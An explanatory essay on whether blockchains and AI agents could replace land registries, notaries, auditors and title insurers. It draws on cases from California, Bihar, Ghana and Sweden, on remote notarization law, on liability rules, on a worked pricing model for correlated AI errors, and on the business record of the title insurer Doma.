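A single forgery shows where a tamper-proof ledger stops being useful. A forger in California looks up the owner of a house in the public records, types a deed that transfers it to a company the forger controls, signs in the owner's name and gets a notary's certificate with a false identity document. The county recorder checks the format and the fee, and accepts the deed. If the county kept its records on a blockchain, the following would happen:

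1. Software computes a hash from the scanned deed. The calculation treats a forged signature exactly like a genuine one.
2. The hash goes into a block with a time stamp. From now on, anyone with the file can show that it existed by that date.
3. Other computers check that the block follows the rules of the network and connects to the block before it, then copy it.
4. New blocks pile up on top, and each one makes the entry harder to change.
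5. A year later, a buyer's software computes the hash again from the deed. It matches.

These checks all give correct answers. The file existed on that date and nobody has altered it since. Even a corrected spelling mistake would show up in the ledger. But the owner never signed, and none of the five steps includes asking her whether she did.

A tamper-proof record can still hold a false entry, which is the entry problem. *Pause the Blockchain Legal Revolution* (Mik, 2019), a summary of an article Mik wrote with the law professor Kelvin Low, traces part of the confusion about this to the word "validation". Programmers use it for a check that a transaction meets the technical rules, while lawyers take it to mean a finding that somebody had the authority to make the transaction. The summary also mentions LegalFling, a now-closed service for recording consent to sex on a blockchain, whose disclaimer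 admitted that it "has limitations in case one of the parties blatantly lies".

Even if the house itself is put on the ledger as a digital token, a thief can still steal it, but needs the owner's secret key instead of her signature. A transfer made with a stolen key is technically valid. Mik points out that most fraudsters already target owners rather than the registry, and predicts that moving to blockchains would simply produce more cybercrime. If so, a tamper-proof record would protect against a kind of attack that few fraudsters attempt.

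Some archives do need protection. Officials in Honduras allegedly rewrote the database. Konashevych cites the Ukrainian tax office, which lost three terabytes of electronic records, more than half a million documents. Full copies on many computers would have survived, but hashes alone could not have restored the documents. Hashes also do not stop a corrupt official from making a false entry through the proper channel.

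Paper records have the same weakness, since a county's deed books would preserve a forged deed just as well as a blockchain would. But unlike blockchain, better deed books never led anyone to propose eliminating notaries and title insurers.

### Where the first entry comes from

A blockchain can hold a bitcoin's complete history because the bitcoin was created on it, but land has owners long before anyone builds a register. When a plot first enters the register, someone has to survey the boundaries, read the old papers, hear objections and decide who owns it. Arruñada listed this step, called first registration, as one of two jobs that would still fall to the state under any blockchain system, along with deciding what weight the entries carry in court.

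The land records that would go into a blockchain are often poor. Most developing countries still have paper land maps with large gaps, according to the World Bank's *Keeping it clean*, which argues that records must be accurate and digital before a blockchain is useful. There is also no good time to switch to a blockchain registry. Konashevych, who defends the technology, notes that there is never a day when all of a country's land disputes are settled.

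The Indian state of Bihar is an extreme case. A 2019 rule let officials refuse to register a sale unless the seller produced a jamabandi, an entry in the state's landholding records. SCC Online's *SC quashes Bihar rule on mutation proof for property registration* (2025) reports that India's Supreme Court struck down the rule as arbitrary in November 2025. The court noted that 80 per cent of Bihar's jamabandis were still in the names of dead ancestors, so most sellers could not comply. In the same judgment, it urged the government to explore blockchain land records, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *SC for nationwide property law reforms, use of blockchain*. If Bihar hashed its landholding records as they stand, they would be tamper-proof, but most would still name people who have died.

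Accurate entries also have to be updated when land changes hands. Buenos Aires carried out a large titling programme in the late 2000s, and property investment and tax revenue rose. The World Bank reports that people have made 78 per cent of transfers since then informally, without registering them, so the records are going out of date even though nobody has tampered with them.

### When does a token transfer a house?

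A token transfers a house only if the law gives it that effect. Konashevych calls a token "just a record in the ledger", with no more automatic legal meaning than a line on a piece of paper, and in 2020 he knew of no country whose law let a token carry title to land. If the German couple had bought their house by token without using a notary, they would not even have had a good contract claim.

A legislature could change this, but it would have to decide much more than whether the law recognizes tokens. Arruñada lists some of the other questions: whether a blockchain entry or an earlier paper deed takes precedence when they conflict, how to move a plot from the old register to the new one, how to stop an owner from using the move to escape a mortgage, and what happens to rights that come from a court order or an inheritance.

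The statute would also have to cover splits in the ledger. When the users of a public blockchain disagree about its rules, the ledger can divide into two that share a history but differ from then on. By Mik's count, there were at least five versions of Bitcoin by 2019. Someone who held a coin before a split holds one on each ledger afterwards, which is harmless or even profitable. But two ledgers that list different owners for the same house are a serious problem, and nothing in the software determines which one is the land register.

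Vermont took a small step by changing its rules of evidence, and the company Propy eventually filed a couple of paper deeds that carried a blockchain address. Propy wanted a further law under which an entry on its own blockchain would count as notice to the whole world, regardless of the town's records. Vermont's Secretary of State wrote in 2019 that blockchains "do not solve any problems" the state has.

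Arruñada warns that judges who distrust the record find reasons to prefer other evidence, such as a buyer's bad faith, so a statute that gives the record priority may still fail. Georgia's Constitutional Court went further in 2017, a year after the registry agreed to its blockchain pilot, and removed the legal presumption that registry entries were correct. A hash can show a judge that an extract is unaltered, but it cannot restore the presumption that its contents are true.

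The Indian judgment considers legal and technological reform together. PRS Legislative Research's *Land Records and Titles in India* explains that a registered sale deed in India records a transfer but does not guarantee ownership. Buyers have to verify ownership themselves, and the court observed that property disputes make up two thirds of the country's civil litigation. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, the court wanted the state to guarantee titles and asked the Law Commission to consider reforms to at least six statutes. Guaranteeing titles would be a larger change than adopting a blockchain, and India could do it with an ordinary database.

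### The case for public blockchains

Konashevych thinks critics attack a badly designed system. They often complain that a permanent ledger makes mistakes permanent. He answers that the old entry stays visible, but someone can add a corrected version, and users treat the latest one as current because every entry has a time stamp. If an owner has lost the key needed to make the correction, a trusted validator can publish a notice that the old entry is invalid.

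In his design, citizens put their own records on a public blockchain and ask a government agency to confirm them there. The agency does not control the ledger, so it cannot quietly delete or rewrite records, as the operators of a permissioned ledger could. He also objects to Georgia's practice of hashing an official database, because it leaves two sources that may disagree.

This answers the objection about permanence quite well, at least for written records, although undoing a transfer of the token itself is harder. But a rule that the latest entry wins treats a second fraud the same as a correction, so a forger could prevail by writing last. The record's reliability then depends on the agency that confirms the entries, and that agency does what a land registry does today. Konashevych accepts this. He writes that lawful registration remains a job for public bodies and other intermediaries,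 and that a blockchain supplies only one of a notary's functions, the time stamp, although he hopes later software will automate more.

Arruñada and Konashevych disagree more about how to store records than about intermediaries. Arruñada considers public blockchains unsuitable for land because they can split, and he doubts that any state would give up the final say over ownership. Konashevych considers private ledgers pointless. If both are right, no kind of blockchain has much to offer a registry that already works. British Columbia's authority made a decision consistent with this conclusion when it chose the ordinary database over a working prototype.

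### Four land purchases in Ghana

The case for blockchains should be stronger where existing institutions are bad. *Opportunism and the limits of blockchain as urban land governance* (Kavaarpuo, Ameyaw and colleagues, 2026) examines Ghana, where families and chiefs hold 80 to 90 per cent of undeveloped land under customary rules. A buyer there can deal with the right family and still pay the wrong member. In one case that reached the Supreme Court, two official searches on the same land found fourteen different sellers between 1984 and 2014.

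The four researchers studied their own purchases of family land in Accra, Kumasi, Sunyani or Wa, keeping notes on these and on other people's deals. They defend this method by arguing that nobody tells an interviewer "I delayed the deed to get a bribe". They listed eight kinds of cheating that a buyer faces before a sale and seven after it. They rated custom alone, custom combined with state registration, and a blockchain system against each kind, from 0 (ineffective) to 2 (effective). They scored separately before agreeing on joint ratings.

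Before the sale, the blockchain did better on four of the eight problems, including false claims of ownership, misleading advertising and middlemen who charge for access. After the sale, it did better on only one of the seven, the hold-up, in which one side exploits the other's having already committed money. The paper also says that a blockchain system would eliminate double sales if it captured every deal but, somewhat inconsistently, does not count this as an advantage in its summary.

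The purchase in Wa explains the low marks after the sale. The researcher who bought the plot had a registered deed, but other members of the selling family sold the land again, and the second buyer started building. The police stepped in for the researcher because of the deed, at a cost, and the matter ended when the researcher paid the relatives half the original price of the land. A perfect record of the first sale would have changed little, since nobody was confused about it. The deed helped because the police were willing to enforce it.

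None of the four had bought land through a blockchain, so their ratings compare two systems they had struggled with and a hypothetical one. The comparison also makes the generous assumptions that the parties clear up ownership before a plot goes on the ledger and that nobody makes deals outside it. Kavaarpuo and colleagues acknowledge that if Ghana's existing institutions got the same clean-up, the blockchain's main remaining advantage would be speed. The study is a useful catalogue of how buyers get cheated and at what stage, but it cannot measure how often each trick occurs or how much a real blockchain would reduce it. Four purchases by land experts may also not be typical.

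Kavaarpuo, the lead researcher, had earlier co-written a more hopeful paper. *Skin lands in Ghana and application of blockchain technology* (Mintah, Baako and colleagues, 2020) predicted that certainty of title would bring in lenders and developers. The later study rejects that optimism. Even the 2020 paper made the certainty depend on first resolving a list of existing problems.

### Finding the facts and giving them legal effect

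A tamper-proof record can fail to settle ownership for two reasons. The first is that facts in the record may be wrong or missing, which better software can partly fix. The World Bank expects satellite images and machine learning to help countries complete their land records cheaply. In Bihar, a program could match landholding records with death records and suggest likely heirs. A registry could have software compare the signature on a new deed with older ones, and contact the owner before accepting it. But software can't establish some facts because no data about them exists. Someone had to ask the relatives in Wa whether they had agreed to the sale, and they had a reason to lie.

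The other problem is that even an accurate record settles ownership only if the law gives it that effect. If a program traced every plot in Bihar to the right heir, the heirs would still have only presumptive titles until the law changed. Conversely, when title registration protects an innocent buyer, the law makes the buyer the owner even though the entry rests on a fraud.

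## How do laws keep intermediaries in place?

The laws that give a register entry its effect also govern how people make the entry and who may help them. A form rule prescribes how people carry out an act, for example by signing a deed on paper. A reserved act is one that only a licensed person may perform, such as certifying a signature as a notary. A mandatory service is one that people must buy, such as the statutory audit. These rules often overlap. German law, for example, requires the couple to use a notary and also restricts who may be one.

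Even an AI agent that never made a mistake would need a different change in the law for each kind of rule:

| Rule | Example | What would have to change for an AI agent to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Form rule | Swedish sellers must sign the deed by hand | The law accepts electronic deeds and treats a signature made by software as the owner's own |
| Reserved act | Only a notary may issue a notarial certificate | The state licenses software, or lets a licensed company act without a human professional |
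| Mandatory service | Companies above a certain size must have an audit | The law accepts an AI's report as an audit, or drops the duty and leaves companies to choose |

### Sweden's signature rule

Sweden is a good place to study a form rule on its own, because a land sale there needs no notary. Anyone may draft the contract, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Real estate investment in Sweden*. But the parties must sign the deed in ink, and a contract that breaks the form rules is void. The Swedish Supreme Court repeated that such contracts are void in a 2012 judgment published by Sveriges Domstolar, the country's courts service.

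Chapter 4, section 1 of Sweden's Land Code requires a purchase document that the seller and the buyer sign. The statute does not mention a pen, but authorities have read this as ink on paper, as the government inquiry report *Digitala fastighetsköp & Förköpsrätt vid fastighetstransaktioner* (Utredningen om en ny förköpslag, 2024) explains.

Lantmäteriet, the land registration authority, takes the same view in *Digitalt och fysiskt undertecknande av handlingar* (2023). It treats a handwritten signature as a condition of validity rather than a matter of evidence, so a digital signature is not enough even if it might identify the seller more reliably. The EU's regulation on electronic signatures does not change this, because it leaves national rules on form in place. A special provision lets a seller sign the contract with the estate agent electronically, but the seller must still sign by hand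 to sell the house.

This rule kept the Swedish blockchain trial from moving on to real sales. *Digitalisering, formkrav och fastighetsöverlåtelser* (Lindström, 2019), a bachelor's thesis in law, described a transfer that the participants carried out entirely on the blockchain, alongside an ordinary paper sale that gave it legal effect. Lindström noted that Norway had already changed its law to accept digital documents, and thought someone would eventually propose the same change in Sweden.

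### Does the rule still apply in 2026?

The proposal came in 2024, but the rule still applies. Its history goes back much further than the blockchain trial:

- In 2002 the government ordered a review of form rules that stood in the way of electronic documents. The working group reported in 2003 that the Land Code ruled out electronic sales, but advised against changing it. Few people had electronic signatures, and nobody was sure how to archive them for decades.
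- In 2006 parliament allowed electronic applications for registration, and in 2011 the government opened this route for the most common types, according to Lantmäteriet's *Utökad möjlighet till elektronisk ingivning i inskrivningsärenden*. In practice, applicants often send a PDF copy of a deed signed in ink.
- In 2018 the authority concluded in Lantmäteriet's *Fastighetsöverlåtelser i en digital tid* that a qualified electronic signature, the strictest of three grades in EU law, could serve the purposes of the rule.
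- In May 2024 the inquiry proposed new wording that would let the parties sign by hand or "in another way". Paper would remain an option. Lantmäteriet followed in June with similar proposals for other land documents.

The inquiry wanted the change to take effect together with a state electronic identity, which it expected in 2026. About 8.4 million people already had BankID, an electronic identity issued by banks, but its signatures are one grade below qualified signatures. The EU has since tightened its rules, and Digg, the government's digital agency, noted that providers must now identify people at the "high" assurance level before issuing certificates for qualified signatures. The inquiry had listed BankID one level below that.

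Parliament amended the Land Code in 2026 to add checks. The Swedish government proposed changes to the chapters on registration but not to the signature rule in chapter 4 (Regeringen, 2026). The resulting act still puts an application on hold unless two witnesses have attested the seller's signature (Svensk författningssamling, 2026). Since 1 July, private buyers must also give a Swedish personal or coordination number, according to Lantmäteriet's *Lagändringar påverkar ansökan om lagfart, inskrivning av tomträttsinnehav och tomträttsupplåtelse* (2026).

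Sweden may soon have a state electronic identity. Regeringen's *En statlig e-legitimation* (2026), a bill from May, proposed that the police issue it under a law taking effect on 1 December 2026. Applicants would have to appear in person and provide a photograph and fingerprints. But electronic deeds would still not be valid unless parliament also changed the Land Code.

Sweden has therefore spent 24 years considering a change of a few words. One reason is that the 2003 group saw little need to change the law while hardly anyone had suitable signatures, and a later inquiry found that hardly anyone used qualified signatures partly because no law required them.

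The report containing the 2024 proposal also made a much more controversial one, to let the state or a municipality take over a buyer's purchase for defence or to fight organised crime. Lantmäteriet supported digital sales but rejected the right to take over purchases in its *Yttrande över betänkandet om en ny förköpslag* (2024). Mäklarsamfundet, the estate agents' association, took the same position. Regelrådet, a council that reviews the cost of new rules, found the report's impact assessment inadequate. It is unclear whether this dispute delayed the signature reform.

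Swedish law has moved faster outside land sales. In June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court accepted an electronically signed power of attorney in a lawsuit, overruling a lower court that had dismissed the appeal (Engstrand 2026, *HFD godtar elektroniskt underskriven fullmakt*). For a land sale, however, Lantmäteriet wants the paper original. An owner can revoke a written power of attorney by taking back or destroying the document, which is impossible with a file that exists in many identical copies.

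### How much would an electronic signature change?

Russia has allowed people to make property deals remotely since 1 July 2026 if they identify themselves by face and voice and use a qualified electronic signature, according to Российская газета's *Россияне с 1 июля смогут оформлять сделки с недвижимостью с помощью биометрии* (2026). Hong Kong, by contrast, excludes land documents from its law on electronic transactions. In 信報's *不得以電子方式訂立物業買賣或租賃協議*, an official of the estate agents' regulator warns that a sale agreement signed electronically may not be binding, and that agents who arrange one risk disciplinary action.

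People also may not use a new method once the law allows it. Britain already permits qualified electronic signatures for property transactions, but parties used them to complete only five registrable transactions in the first quarter of 2026. *Digital signatures uptake stalls in conveyancing sector* (Loc, 2026) cites experts who blame flaws in the Land Registry's guidance.

The Swedish reform would remove the need for a handwritten signature, but a person would still have to sign. The EU regulation defines a signatory as a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company, and expects signatories to keep control of the data they sign with. An AI agent could draft the deed, ask the bank for the loan balance and prepare the application for registration, but the seller would have to approve the sale personally. To let the agent sell the house alone, legislators would also have to decide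 when a signature binds an owner who never saw it.

### Notaries on video

American notary law has changed faster. Legislators have been willing to let signers meet the notary by video instead of in person. Virginia passed the first state law on remote online notarization in 2011, and it took effect in July 2012. The signer usually shows an identity document to the camera and answers questions drawn from personal records. Software checks the document's security features. The notary watches the signing, attaches an electronic seal and keeps a recording.

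Montana followed in 2015, and Texas and Nevada in 2017. Nearly half the states had such laws when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and many others then issued emergency orders. By 2025 more than 40 states had permanent laws. California passed one in 2023 but gave the state until 2030 to set up the system, so a seller there may wait almost two decades longer than one in Virginia.

A federal bill, the SECURE Notarization Act, would allow remote notarization nationwide and require states to recognise each other's remote acts. Members of Congress first introduced it in 2020. The House of Representatives passed versions in 2022 and 2023, but the Senate passed neither, and supporters introduced it again in 2025.

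Germany has taken a smaller step. A 2019 EU directive required member states to let people form companies online, and since August 2022 founders of a German limited company have been able to meet their notary by video. They identify themselves with an electronic identity document and sign with a qualified signature on a platform run by the notaries' federal chamber. The notary still reads the document aloud and answers questions. The procedure does not cover land sales, so the couple buying a house cannot use it.

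These reforms changed where and how documents are notarized, and software took over part of the identity check, but a licensed notary was still required. Remote notarization took about thirteen years to spread from one state to more than 40, even though notaries kept their role and gained customers beyond their own town. A law that removed the notary would probably meet more resistance, so it might take longer to spread.

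### Can software hold the licence?

Notary laws describe notaries in terms that fit only humans. California requires them to be at least 18 and live in the state. The Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts, a model statute that many states have adopted, defines a notary public as an individual commissioned by the state. German notaries need the same legal qualification as judges. Software can fill in a notarial certificate, but under these laws a certificate issued by software alone would not be a notarial act.

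The EU's Audit Directive of 2006 allows only approved auditors and audit firms to carry out statutory audits. When a firm does the audit, an approved human must sign the report on its behalf. Without this requirement, a company might be able to obtain approval and leave both the work and the opinion to AI software.

The rules on holding money leave more room for AI. California grants escrow licences to corporations, not individuals. A licensed escrow company could therefore let AI agents read the title reports, check the conditions and prepare the payments. But the law requires the company to have someone with at least five years of escrow experience at its main office. An AI agent could not hold the licence itself, because it is not a legal person and cannot own a corporation's assets or owe its debts.

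Regulators have begun to test how much of its work a licensed firm may leave to software. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help clients recover small debts. The AI does much of the work, but the licence requires named solicitors to answer for everything it produces.

Some recent laws, by contrast, explicitly reserve a role for people. Italy's AI law of September 2025 allows members of the intellectual professions, which include notaries and accountants, to use AI only for supporting tasks, and human work must predominate. They must also tell clients which AI systems they use. Utah passed a law in 2024 that bars public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do much the same. Neither the Utah law nor the Ohio bill was written with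 notaries in mind, but both would block the most direct way for software to get a licence.

So an AI agent may not notarize a deed or sign a statutory audit opinion on its own in any of these places, and it may handle escrow money only on behalf of a licensed company. None of the 2025 measures would change that. Legislators could change it without recognizing software as a legal person, for example by letting a licensed company issue certificates from an approved system. The company would then bear the liability that comes with the licence.

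### Dropping the duty to buy an audit

Mandatory services can disappear without any new technology. EU law requires audits only for medium-sized and large companies and for those of special public interest, such as banks and listed companies. Member states decide whether to require them for smaller companies. Sweden used to require an audit of every limited company, but since November 2010 a company can opt out if it stays within at least two of three limits: three employees, 1.5 million kronor in assets and 3 million kronor in turnover.

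For the smallest companies, ending the audit requirement removed the auditor more completely than any AI tool has. A small Swedish company may now ask an AI agent to look for errors in its accounts, hire an auditor anyway or do neither. Lenders can still make an audit a condition of a loan.

Sweden's National Audit Office, which reviews government policy, concluded in 2017 that the costs of ending mandatory audits for small companies had exceeded the benefits. This is some evidence that the audits protected people other than the companies that paid for them, such as creditors and the tax authority. The office earns no fees from auditing small companies, so it had no direct financial interest in restoring the requirement.

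### Protection of outsiders or of income?

Such rules have two common explanations. One is that they protect buyers, creditors and others who cannot check a deal themselves. The other is rent-seeking, which means using the law to obtain income that competition would not provide.

The Swedish signature rule fits the first explanation better. According to the 2024 inquiry, its drafters wanted to make the change of ownership clear to the buyer, the seller and third parties, and to make people think before they sold. No profession earns a fee from the rule, and Mäklarsamfundet, the estate agents' association, backed the proposal for digital property sales. But the drafters' purposes do not explain why the rule has lasted so long, since the authority in charge of the register concluded in 2018 that an electronic signature could serve them at least as well. Inertia and the slow arrival of a suitable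 identity system explain more of the delay than either explanation does.

Compulsory notaries are a harder case because they earn their living from the rule that requires people to use them. German law fixes their fees, which rise with the price of the house, and limits their number to what the state thinks necessary. These rules restrict competition much as a cartel would. Defenders reply that fixed fees keep notaries from undercutting each other by doing fewer checks, and that fees from expensive sales help cover the work on cheaper ones.

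Research commissioned by interested parties has not settled the matter. In 2007 a University of Bremen study for the European Commission, which was then promoting competition in the professions, found that countries with stricter regulation of property transfers had higher prices without better service. Peter Murray of Harvard, in a study commissioned by the European notaries' association, judged the notarial system much more favourably. Countries are difficult to compare because a notary's fee in one may replace a lawyer's fee or an insurance premium in another.

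The EU's Court of Justice has accepted part of each explanation. In 2011 it ruled that Germany and five other countries could not reserve the notary profession for their own citizens, a restriction that protected local notaries and did little for buyers. But in *Piringer* (2017), it let Austria refuse a signature that a Czech lawyer had certified for the Austrian land register. The Court agreed that allowing only notaries to certify these signatures could help keep the register reliable.

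Incumbents also cite the need for protection when reform threatens their work, so their statements are weak evidence for either side. *Property lawyers warn against rushed digital reforms* (Loc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a group of British property lawyers said the government's plans for faster digital home sales could undermine safeguards. They may be right, but they would also have to adapt their business to the changes.

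Sweden has a state-guaranteed land register but neither compulsory notaries nor title insurance. Outsiders can therefore be protected without a notary at every sale, which weakens the claim that Germany's rule is indispensable. But Sweden still has people other than the parties check sales. It kept the witnesses and the registry's review, and in 2026 it added the identity requirements to make the property market safer.

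Digital reform can give a protected profession more work. Under a Greek reform described in Newpost's *Μεταβιβάσεις ακινήτων* (2026), notaries collect the documents for a property transfer, handle the tax steps and record the transfer in the land register. Citizens visit fewer offices but depend more on the notary.

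## Who pays when an intermediary is wrong?

Even if the law no longer required any intermediaries, buyers and lenders would still want someone to pay when a check fails. Today, a Californian who loses a house to an old ownership claim seeks compensation from an insurance company, and an English owner seeks it from the state, but an investor who trusted a bad audit may recover nothing.

### Cover for losses today

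A title insurer pays whether or not anyone was careless. The buyer pays a single premium at purchase, and the insurer covers them for as long as they own the house, usually up to the purchase price, plus the legal costs of defending the title. It does not cover defects the buyer knew about or most problems that arise after the purchase.

In England and Wales, the state does a similar job. An owner who loses out because of a mistake in the register can claim compensation from HM Land Registry without proving that an official was at fault. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) reports more than 4.4 million applications in 2024–25. The agency identified 86 of them as fraudulent and paid out on four claims for fraud and forgery. The payments came to £398,964, or about nine pence per application, according to Today's Conveyancer, which adds that they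 may concern fraud from earlier years. The total excludes compensation for the registry's own mistakes, and any fraud not yet detected. Germany has no such compensation fund, and the state there is liable only if a registry official was at fault.

Notaries' insurance and bond cover varies widely. A California notary's $15,000 bond protects only the public, because the bonding company pays the victim and then demands the money back from the notary. Notaries who want protection for themselves have to buy errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. German notaries must carry insurance of at least €500,000 per claim. Their professional chambers buy further cover, which includes deliberate wrongdoing that ordinary liability insurance excludes.

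Licensed escrow companies in California post a bond of $25,000 to $50,000, far less than the price of one house. They must also join a fund that covers clients' money if the company's staff steal it. In many states, a title insurer also promises to pay the lender, and sometimes the buyer, if its agent steals the money or ignores the closing instructions.

Auditors have the most limited liability relative to the possible losses. They pay only if they were negligent, and in England they usually owe a duty to the company they audit, not to individual investors who bought its shares. Germany also caps the amount. When the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, €1.9 billion of the cash listed in its accounts turned out not to exist. At the time, the cap on a negligent auditor's liability was €4 million for audits of listed companies. Parliament raised this cap to €16 million in 2021 and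 removed it for gross negligence, but the missing money was still more than a hundred times the new cap. The United States has no general cap.

Defenders of caps on auditors' liability argue that one huge claim could destroy an audit firm, and that only four firms are large enough to audit most big companies. Under a cap, shareholders and creditors bear the losses that the auditor does not pay.

Liability is therefore a smaller barrier to AI in some roles than it first appears. A software company could easily match a $15,000 bond, but would find it much harder to match a title insurer's promise to cover the full price of a house for decades.

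### Where the title premium goes

The best published figures on what this kind of promise costs come from title insurance. American title insurers wrote $18.6 billion in premiums in 2025, according to *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), a report by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Their loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims and the cost of handling them, was 4.4 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent for property and casualty insurance, which includes home and car insurance.

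The average title policy brought in $1,367, and insurers paid $51 per policy for losses and the cost of handling them. The industry paid more than $667 million in claims in 2025, slightly less than in 2024, according to the trade association ALTA. HousingWire's *Title insurance premiums rise to $4.5B in Q1* reports nearly $151 million in claims for the first quarter of 2026, down from about $161 million a year earlier, although premiums rose.

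Most of the premium goes to the people who sell the policies and search the records. Payments to title agents made up 72.6 per cent of the insurers' operating expenses, or about $13 billion, and the insurers' own staff another 16.1 per cent. Expenses used up 98.5 per cent of premiums, and the remainder did not cover claims. The industry still made a $1.3 billion profit because it also earns other fees and investment income.

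A low loss ratio can mean that the searches work. A title insurer can find an old mortgage and have the seller pay it off before the sale, whereas a car insurer cannot prevent most accidents. But a low ratio can also mean that buyers pay too much. Most buyers take the title company their estate agent or lender recommends, so title agents have more reason to compete for referrals than to cut prices. The figures do not show how much of the $13 billion pays for checking and how much for selling. AI could make the searches much cheaper without reducing what title agents spend to win customers.

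England's costs follow a similar pattern, without the sales agents. The registry spent £438 million in 2024–25 (*Financial statements*, 2025), or roughly £100 per application. Three quarters of the spending went on staff. Checking and recording cost about a thousand times as much as the fraud payments.

### A simple price formula

The fee for any guaranteed check has to cover three costs:

fee = cost of checking + (chance of error × average loss) + cost of capital held for bad years

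In this invented example, a company checks 10,000 house sales a year, at a cost of $600 each, and guarantees the results. It misses a problem in one sale out of 1,000, and each missed problem costs $50,000 on average, so the expected loss is $50 per sale. That is close to what American title insurers pay per policy.

On average, the company faces ten claims a year. If the errors are independent, meaning that one mistake does not make another more likely, the number stays fairly close to ten. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. By that standard, the company must be able to pay 19 claims. The nine claims above the average would cost $450,000, or $45 per sale. If investors want a 10 per cent annual return for keeping that money available, the capital adds about $5 to the fee, bringing it to $655.

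If AI cuts the cost of a check to $100 and everything else stays the same, the fee falls to $155. The share of the fee that covers losses and capital rises from 8 to 35 per cent. Further cuts in the cost of checking can save at most $100, so the size and pattern of the errors matter more.

### One flaw in a thousand files

Human searchers in different offices tend to make different mistakes, but an AI system can make the same mistake everywhere. For instance, it might misread a certain mortgage release form in every file that contains it.

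Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a flaw like this affects 1,000 of the company's 10,000 sales, and that the system makes no other errors. The company still averages ten claims a year (1 per cent of 1,000), but they all come in one year in 100, when it has 1,000 claims and owes $50 million.

To survive that year, the company needs $49.5 million on top of the $500,000 its fees bring in for expected losses. That is $4,950 per sale, and a 10 per cent annual cost of capital adds $495 to the fee.

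| Invented costs per sale | Human check | AI check, independent errors | AI check, one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $600 | $100 | $100 |
| Expected loss | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Claims in the year to prepare for | 19 | 19 | 1,000 |
| Cost of capital | $5 | $5 | $495 |
| Fee | $655 | $155 | $645 |

With a shared flaw, the company saves $500 on checking but spends $490 of it on capital. The AI system has the same average error rate as the human searchers, so a test of that rate alone would not reveal the problem.

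This result depends on the numbers chosen, and the company could reduce the cost, for example by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer can use the same capital to back many unrelated risks, such as storms and shipwrecks, so it can charge less than $495. This works less well if most of the reinsurer's other customers rely on the same AI model.

A cheaper remedy is to have people recheck a random sample of files. A flaw that affects a tenth of all files is easy to find this way. If staff recheck one file in every hundred, about 100 flawed sales will go through, on average, before one is rechecked. The bad year would then cost around $5 million instead of $50 million, and the rechecks would add only $6 to the price of each sale. Sampling fails if the human checkers would miss the same problem, or if criminals exploit the flaw quickly.

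Nobody knows the chance of such a flaw. If it were 0.1 per cent, the flaw would fall outside the one-in-200-years standard, and the company would not have to hold capital for it. Customers would pay a low fee, but most would get no compensation in the year the flaw appeared. Human checks are not fully independent either, because a whole profession can, for example, misunderstand a new law.

### The record of Doma

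One company, Doma, has tried selling guarantees on decisions made largely by software. It started in 2016 as States Title and introduced its system commercially in 2018. According to Doma Holdings' annual report for 2023, the usual title search was replaced by an algorithm trained on 30 years of past transactions, which predicted how risky a property was, and the company insured it on that basis. For more than 80 per cent of the orders that went through the system, Doma decided in a minute or less whether to insure. Most customers had the full commitment in under an hour, compared with the three to five days Doma gave as typical for traditional companies.

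Doma's claims look normal. In 2022 it set aside 4.3 per cent of its premiums for claims, down from 4.5 per cent in 2021, according to a reprint of its annual report in InsuranceNewsNet's *DOMA HOLDINGS, INC* (2023). In both years, claims on older policies were lower than expected. Reinsurers also trusted Doma's system enough to take on all the premiums and risk from instantly approved policies in 2020. From February 2021 they took only a quarter, and Doma kept the rest.

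These figures are weaker evidence about the algorithm than they seem, because they include policies from independent agents, who brought in roughly four fifths of Doma's premiums in 2022. The instantly approved policies that Doma reinsured were for refinancing and home equity loans, where the owner stays the same and a title company has often searched the records a few years earlier. That makes risk easier to predict than in a sale between strangers. Doma warned that its reserves might rise as it processed more business through the system, though it expected them to fall in the long run. So the record is good evidence that software can approve refinancing without a surge in claims, but weak evidence that it can do the same for ordinary sales.

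Doma lost $113 million in 2021, $302 million in 2022 and about $124 million in 2023. Part of this was due to the housing market. The average 30-year mortgage rate rose from about 3.1 per cent to 6.4 per cent during 2022, and few people wanted to refinance at the higher rate. The number of orders that Doma's own offices completed fell by 47 per cent. About $97 million of the 2022 loss came from writing down the value of earlier acquisitions, software and offices.

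The shrinking market explains only part of Doma's losses. Doma lost money even in 2021, the best year of the boom, when title insurers as a whole earned $2.5 billion. The NAIC counted 24.1 million residential title policies in 2021 and 16.8 million in 2022, a fall of 30 per cent, but the industry still earned $1.8 billion that year.

Labour was a large part of Doma's trouble. Direct labour costs in its own title and escrow business rose from about $595 per completed order in 2021 to about $1,059 in 2022, because the company completed half as many orders with almost the same payroll. InsuranceNewsNet's reprint attributes the increase partly to hiring ahead of growth that never came and partly to the inefficiency of moving transactions to the new system, which Doma paused in December 2022. Even in 2021, before orders fell, the company spent more than four times as much on direct labour as on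 claims. The algorithm could approve a policy in a minute, but people still had to arrange signings, pay off old loans and deal with lenders.

In 2023 Doma sold its local branches. Title Resources Group, an established title insurer, bought the rest in 2024 for nearly $88 million in cash, according to ALTA's *TRG Completes Deal for Doma* (2024). The technology division became a separate company under the same main investor. The Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Doma Title Insurance Inc* records that Doma's insurance subsidiary merged into Title Resources Guaranty Company at the end of 2025. Policyholders therefore still had an insurer after the company that sold them their policies was gone.

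Doma reduced the cost of one check without an obvious rise in claims, but its other costs remained high. It failed as a business before anyone could learn whether its algorithm had a rare, widespread flaw. A few years without a disaster from such a flaw would be likely even if the risk were real. If the chance were 1 per cent a year, a company would have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding one for five years.

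### Insurers and AI errors in 2025 and 2026

Professionals who use AI usually rely on their existing insurance if something goes wrong. Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, and insurers paid for AI-related losses because nothing excluded them. Insurers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to hacking some twenty years ago, when insurers found themselves covering data breaches they had never priced. They added exclusions to their standard policies, then built a large market in separate cyber insurance.

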